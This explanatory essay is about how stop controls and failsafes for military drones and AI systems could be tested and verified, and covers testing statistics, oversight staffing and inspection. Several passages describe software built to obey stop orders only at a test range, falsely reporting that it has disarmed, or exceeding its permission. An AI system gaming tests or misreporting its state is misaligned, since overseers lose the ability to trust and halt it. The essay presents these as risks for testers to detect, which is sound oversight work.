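Washington has something much closer to an off switch for software that runs on a supplier's computers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Harris and Cho write that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response, and they stayed off until the government lifted the order on 30 June. An allied headquarters that had built its targeting work around either model would have lost access to that model for 18 days, even if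 nobody had accused its country of anything.

A second supplier protects a military much better if no single order can stop both suppliers. If each has a 5 per cent chance of cutting a customer off in a given year, and the two act independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 400. If both companies are American, one order from Washington could stop them together, so the chance of losing both is close to the chance of that order. To guard against this, an ally needs a supplier in another country or a copy of the software that runs on its own computers. A local copy also works when the company itself objects to the war.

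## Whether a failsafe requirement can be checked

A rule that every armed drone must have a working stop control protects people only if someone can check whether a particular drone has one. An armed force can test its own drones by jamming the link and watching what happens, and its main problem is the number of trials it needs. A rival government may not see the drone until it attacks, so it may have no chance to test it.

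### What a stop test has to cover

The easiest stop test, in which an operator who knows what is coming lands one drone on a clear day with a good link, is the least useful because it leaves out the problems of battle. Jamming may block the order or delay it by several seconds. The drone may have a damaged camera, 49 others may have to stop too, and the crew may be eleven hours into a shift. Testers need to try these problems separately and together, because a drone that can handle a late order or a damaged camera may still fail when it has both.

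The Eurasia Review article on losing control of AI also proposes tests of the software. Contractors would have to show what happens when an outside service fails, or when an operator withdraws permission halfway through a task. Evaluators would also set tasks that a system could finish only by exceeding its permission, and fail any that did.

Testers need records that don't come from the software under test, since a fault that keeps a drone from disarming might also make it report that it has disarmed. Radar at the test range can show when the drone turned away, and a separate sensor on the fuze can show when the warhead became safe.

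The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already covers part of what checking a failsafe would involve. It requires testers to assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, and to withhold some test data from the developers so that nobody can tune the system to pass. But the manual, as issued, doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them were not mature.

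The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that there are no established standards for testing whether a system meets the five ethical principles for AI, including "governable", which covers deactivation. A programme can therefore promise that operators can deactivate its drone before anyone has decided how reliably or how quickly the drone must respond.

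### How many clean trials are enough

If a stop control fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does work in all of them, testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The highest failure rate they can't rule out is then about 3/*n*.

| Reliability to be shown | Trials needed, with no failures |
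|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.98% | About 15,000 |

The last row shows the reliability each drone needs for a commander to be 99 per cent sure of stopping all 50 in a group.

A drone that exceeds the 99.9 per cent standard can easily fail a test that requires 2,995 trials without a failure. One that ignores a stop order once in 2,000 times fails half as often as the standard allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. If the testers allow one failure, they need about 4,700 trials.

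At ten minutes each, 3,000 trials take 500 hours, or three weeks of flying around the clock, and they cover only one set of conditions. With four levels of jamming, three kinds of sensor damage, three group sizes, and fresh and tired crews, there are 72 combinations. Running 3,000 trials of each, one after another, would take about four years. The real number of combinations is far larger, since weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways, according to the Department of Defense guidebook.

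Simulation can cover some of the situations that live tests cannot. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing in every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", and it wants testers to check simulations against physical trials. But a simulation contains only the faults its programmers thought of, and few would have included the sheared pin behind the Lohatla accident.

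Some parts of a failsafe are much faster to test than others. If testers run a hundred 20-minute timers side by side, 30 times each, they get 3,000 trials in ten hours. These trials are good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about manufacturing, because a batch in which 2 per cent of timers are defective could still yield 100 sound ones.

Crews take the longest to test. Operators who expect a stop test will watch for it, so a realistic trial hides one fault in a long, dull shift. Running 3,000 trials this way takes 3,000 shifts, and 29 shifts without a failure would show only that crews react in time in at least 90 per cent of cases. An armed force can therefore have much better evidence that a timer will work than that an operator will react in time.

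All these results describe one version of the software. Under Directive 3000.09, the services must test later changes to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features, and some changes may require a new operational test of the whole system. If updates came every two weeks, each would arrive before a three-week test of the previous version had finished.

Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the stop control in separate code that most updates don't change. The guidebook recommends this method, called code isolation. Testers still have to run the stop control together with the rest of the software, because faults can arise between them, as they did between the Navy drone boats' own systems and their autonomy software.

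### Who does the testing in the United States

Contractors and government teams test a weapon during development. Each service's operational test agency then tests it under realistic conditions to find out whether troops can use it effectively. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, oversees these operational tests and reports the results to Congress.

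In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the original posts were filled when Hegseth gave the order.

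The office also oversees fewer weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, counts 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal year 2024 and 173 a year later. Some of the programmes that left the list had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, but the office also removed some because it decided they no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the workload rose from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four.

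DOT&E staff told GAO that they were now responsible for programmes outside their expertise. One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which testers need to understand to judge whether a stop order can get through jamming. DOT&E also says that the Pentagon has gaps in its ability to test unmanned systems and electromagnetic warfare.

Many new weapons may get no independent check. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand that work. Staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

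Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025)). In November 2025 he gave a broader reason for speeding up purchases: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, since soldiers may die waiting for a weapon that is still in testing.

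Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The services still run their own tests. GAO's audit reported a higher risk of hidden problems but no case of a weapon reaching troops with one, though an office with fewer experts is less likely to find such a weapon.

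The pressure for speed continued in 2026 with a memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September, according to ExecutiveGov. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Much of this is sensible, because a second identical review is unlikely to find much. But an official in a hurry can easily decide that a software update isn't material.

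Testers can work faster without testing less. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended adapting test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, which pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. If test ranges could relax rules meant to protect a crew, testers could fit more trials into the same week.

### What a rival could check

From a distance, a drone that finishes an attack a person chose may look exactly like one that chooses its own target. Hindustan Times points out that both can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision.

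Controlling the parts wouldn't help much either. The minicomputer in the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia is an ordinary consumer product. Two major export-control arrangements, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, cover neither the autonomy software for small drones nor the chips that run it.

A stop control can be easier to check than how a weapon chooses its targets. An inspector can see that a drone with no antenna can't receive orders by radio. If a separate timer chip physically disconnects the fuze after 20 minutes, the inspector can find and test the chip without reading the targeting software.

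Inspectors could pick 300 drones at random from a stockpile of 10,000, cut their links and see what they did. If all 300 came down safely, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the stockpile would fail the same test. But the owner could load different software after they left. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a number calculated from its code that changes if anyone alters the code. They could check the software on other drones against it later, but only on the drones that the owner showed them.

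Software can also be written to cheat on tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them than on the road. A drone could similarly be programmed to obey stop orders only at a test range. Governments would also be reluctant to show a rival how their drones respond to jamming, because the rival could use that knowledge to defeat the drones.

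Sealed logs would give investigators a record to examine after an attack. A drone could record every order and response, and its owner could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral body. Anyone who later obtained the log could tell whether it had changed since then, but not whether it was accurate to begin with or whether the owner had left out some flights. An attack drone usually destroys its log when it explodes, so it would have to send a copy home first, over a link that the enemy may be jamming.

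Wreckage shows what a country used in an attack. But it becomes available only after the harm is done, and the most useful pieces tend to come from drones that failed to explode. Russia could also encrypt the kind of software that investigators read after the Zaporizhzhia attack. The attacked country usually holds the wreckage, so other governments have to trust one side's account or send their own experts.

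Mines are easier to check. If 29 mines from a batch all destroyed themselves on time, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the batch met the 1996 rules' limit of 10 per cent failures. Showing with the same confidence that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days would take about 3,000 mines. The mechanism is set at the factory, so a software update can't change it after the test. Sample tests can still mislead, as the high failure rate of American mines in the Gulf War showed. The 1996 rules also rely on governments' own reports rather than on inspectors.

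Drone makers could copy the mine's advantage by putting the time limit in a sealed hardware timer. The owner could then no longer extend the limit for a longer mission, but could still secretly remove the timer. Doing so would gain the owner fairly little. In the earlier example of drones under jamming, removing the timer raises the chance of a hit from 0.35 to 0.39, while also letting the drones attack targets that nobody had chosen could raise it to 0.60. A government is therefore more likely to accept a rule on timers that can't be fully checked than an equally hard-to-check ban on drones that choose their own targets.

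### Requirements that could be enforced

An armed force could refuse to field a weapon until its maker had demonstrated the stop control under conditions that independent testers chose. This would answer the objection that a written policy doesn't prove the control works. Eurasia Review proposes that programmes report how long it takes to withdraw a system's authority everywhere it is deployed, along with the workload and faults present during the test.

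The amount of testing needed depends on the standard. About 300 trials of ten minutes each take 50 hours, which most programmes could manage for a few important conditions. It would make sense to demand 99.9 per cent reliability from timers and interlocks, which are easy to test, and 99 per cent from the radio link. Any delay can still lead to deaths in a war. The Pentagon's guidebook leaves open whether it would be ethical to use a system that has shown unintended behaviour and remains partly untested, but could save lives if troops got it immediately.

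Approval could also expire unless officials renewed it using current evidence. This would partly address the worry about entrenchment, because people who wanted to keep a weapon would have to make the case for it again. If a major software change also ended the approval, officials could not rely on tests of the old software to justify using the new version. A fixed period alone is a poor safeguard against this, because a weapon updated every two weeks could receive 78 updates during the three-year approval period in the Coons-Reed bill.

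Approval might run out in the middle of an offensive. A short extension signed by a named senior officer would deal with this, although officers could come to sign extensions automatically. Hegseth's counter-drone memo already provides for time-limited approvals, but they are meant to let troops use a system before the long-term paperwork is complete.

Opening the logs to outside review would answer the objection that armed forces assess their own compliance. Auditors with security clearance could tell Congress how many stop orders crews had sent, how many had worked and how long the slowest had taken, without publishing any tactics. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for cyber weapons. A weapon gets full marks for its records only if a body outside the unit that used it can review a log of every action. It gets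 half marks for its abort command if the command depends on a channel that may be unavailable.

Nayak and colleagues combine these marks with others into a total, using weights they describe as illustrative. A weapon with a weak abort command could still pass on its total if its other marks were perfect, so they also require a minimum mark in each category. A failsafe rule for drones needs the same minimums, because excellent records don't make up for a drone that can't be stopped. Outside review also costs money and risks leaks. A recorder raises the price of a $400 drone by a far larger percentage than that of a $30 million jet. Crews may also hesitate to send a stop order if a failed one will count against them.

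Finally, each force could be required to show that it can fight without the system. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential tasks without the AI, so that they never become too dependent on it to switch it off. This answers the objection that a commander won't use a stop control if using it means losing the battle. During an exercise, an umpire could switch off a brigade's drones without warning and see whether the brigade held its position for a day. If the brigade spent five of its 50 training days a year this way, it would lose a tenth of its practice with its main weapons. Most of that time would still be useful as practice for fighting under heavy jamming.
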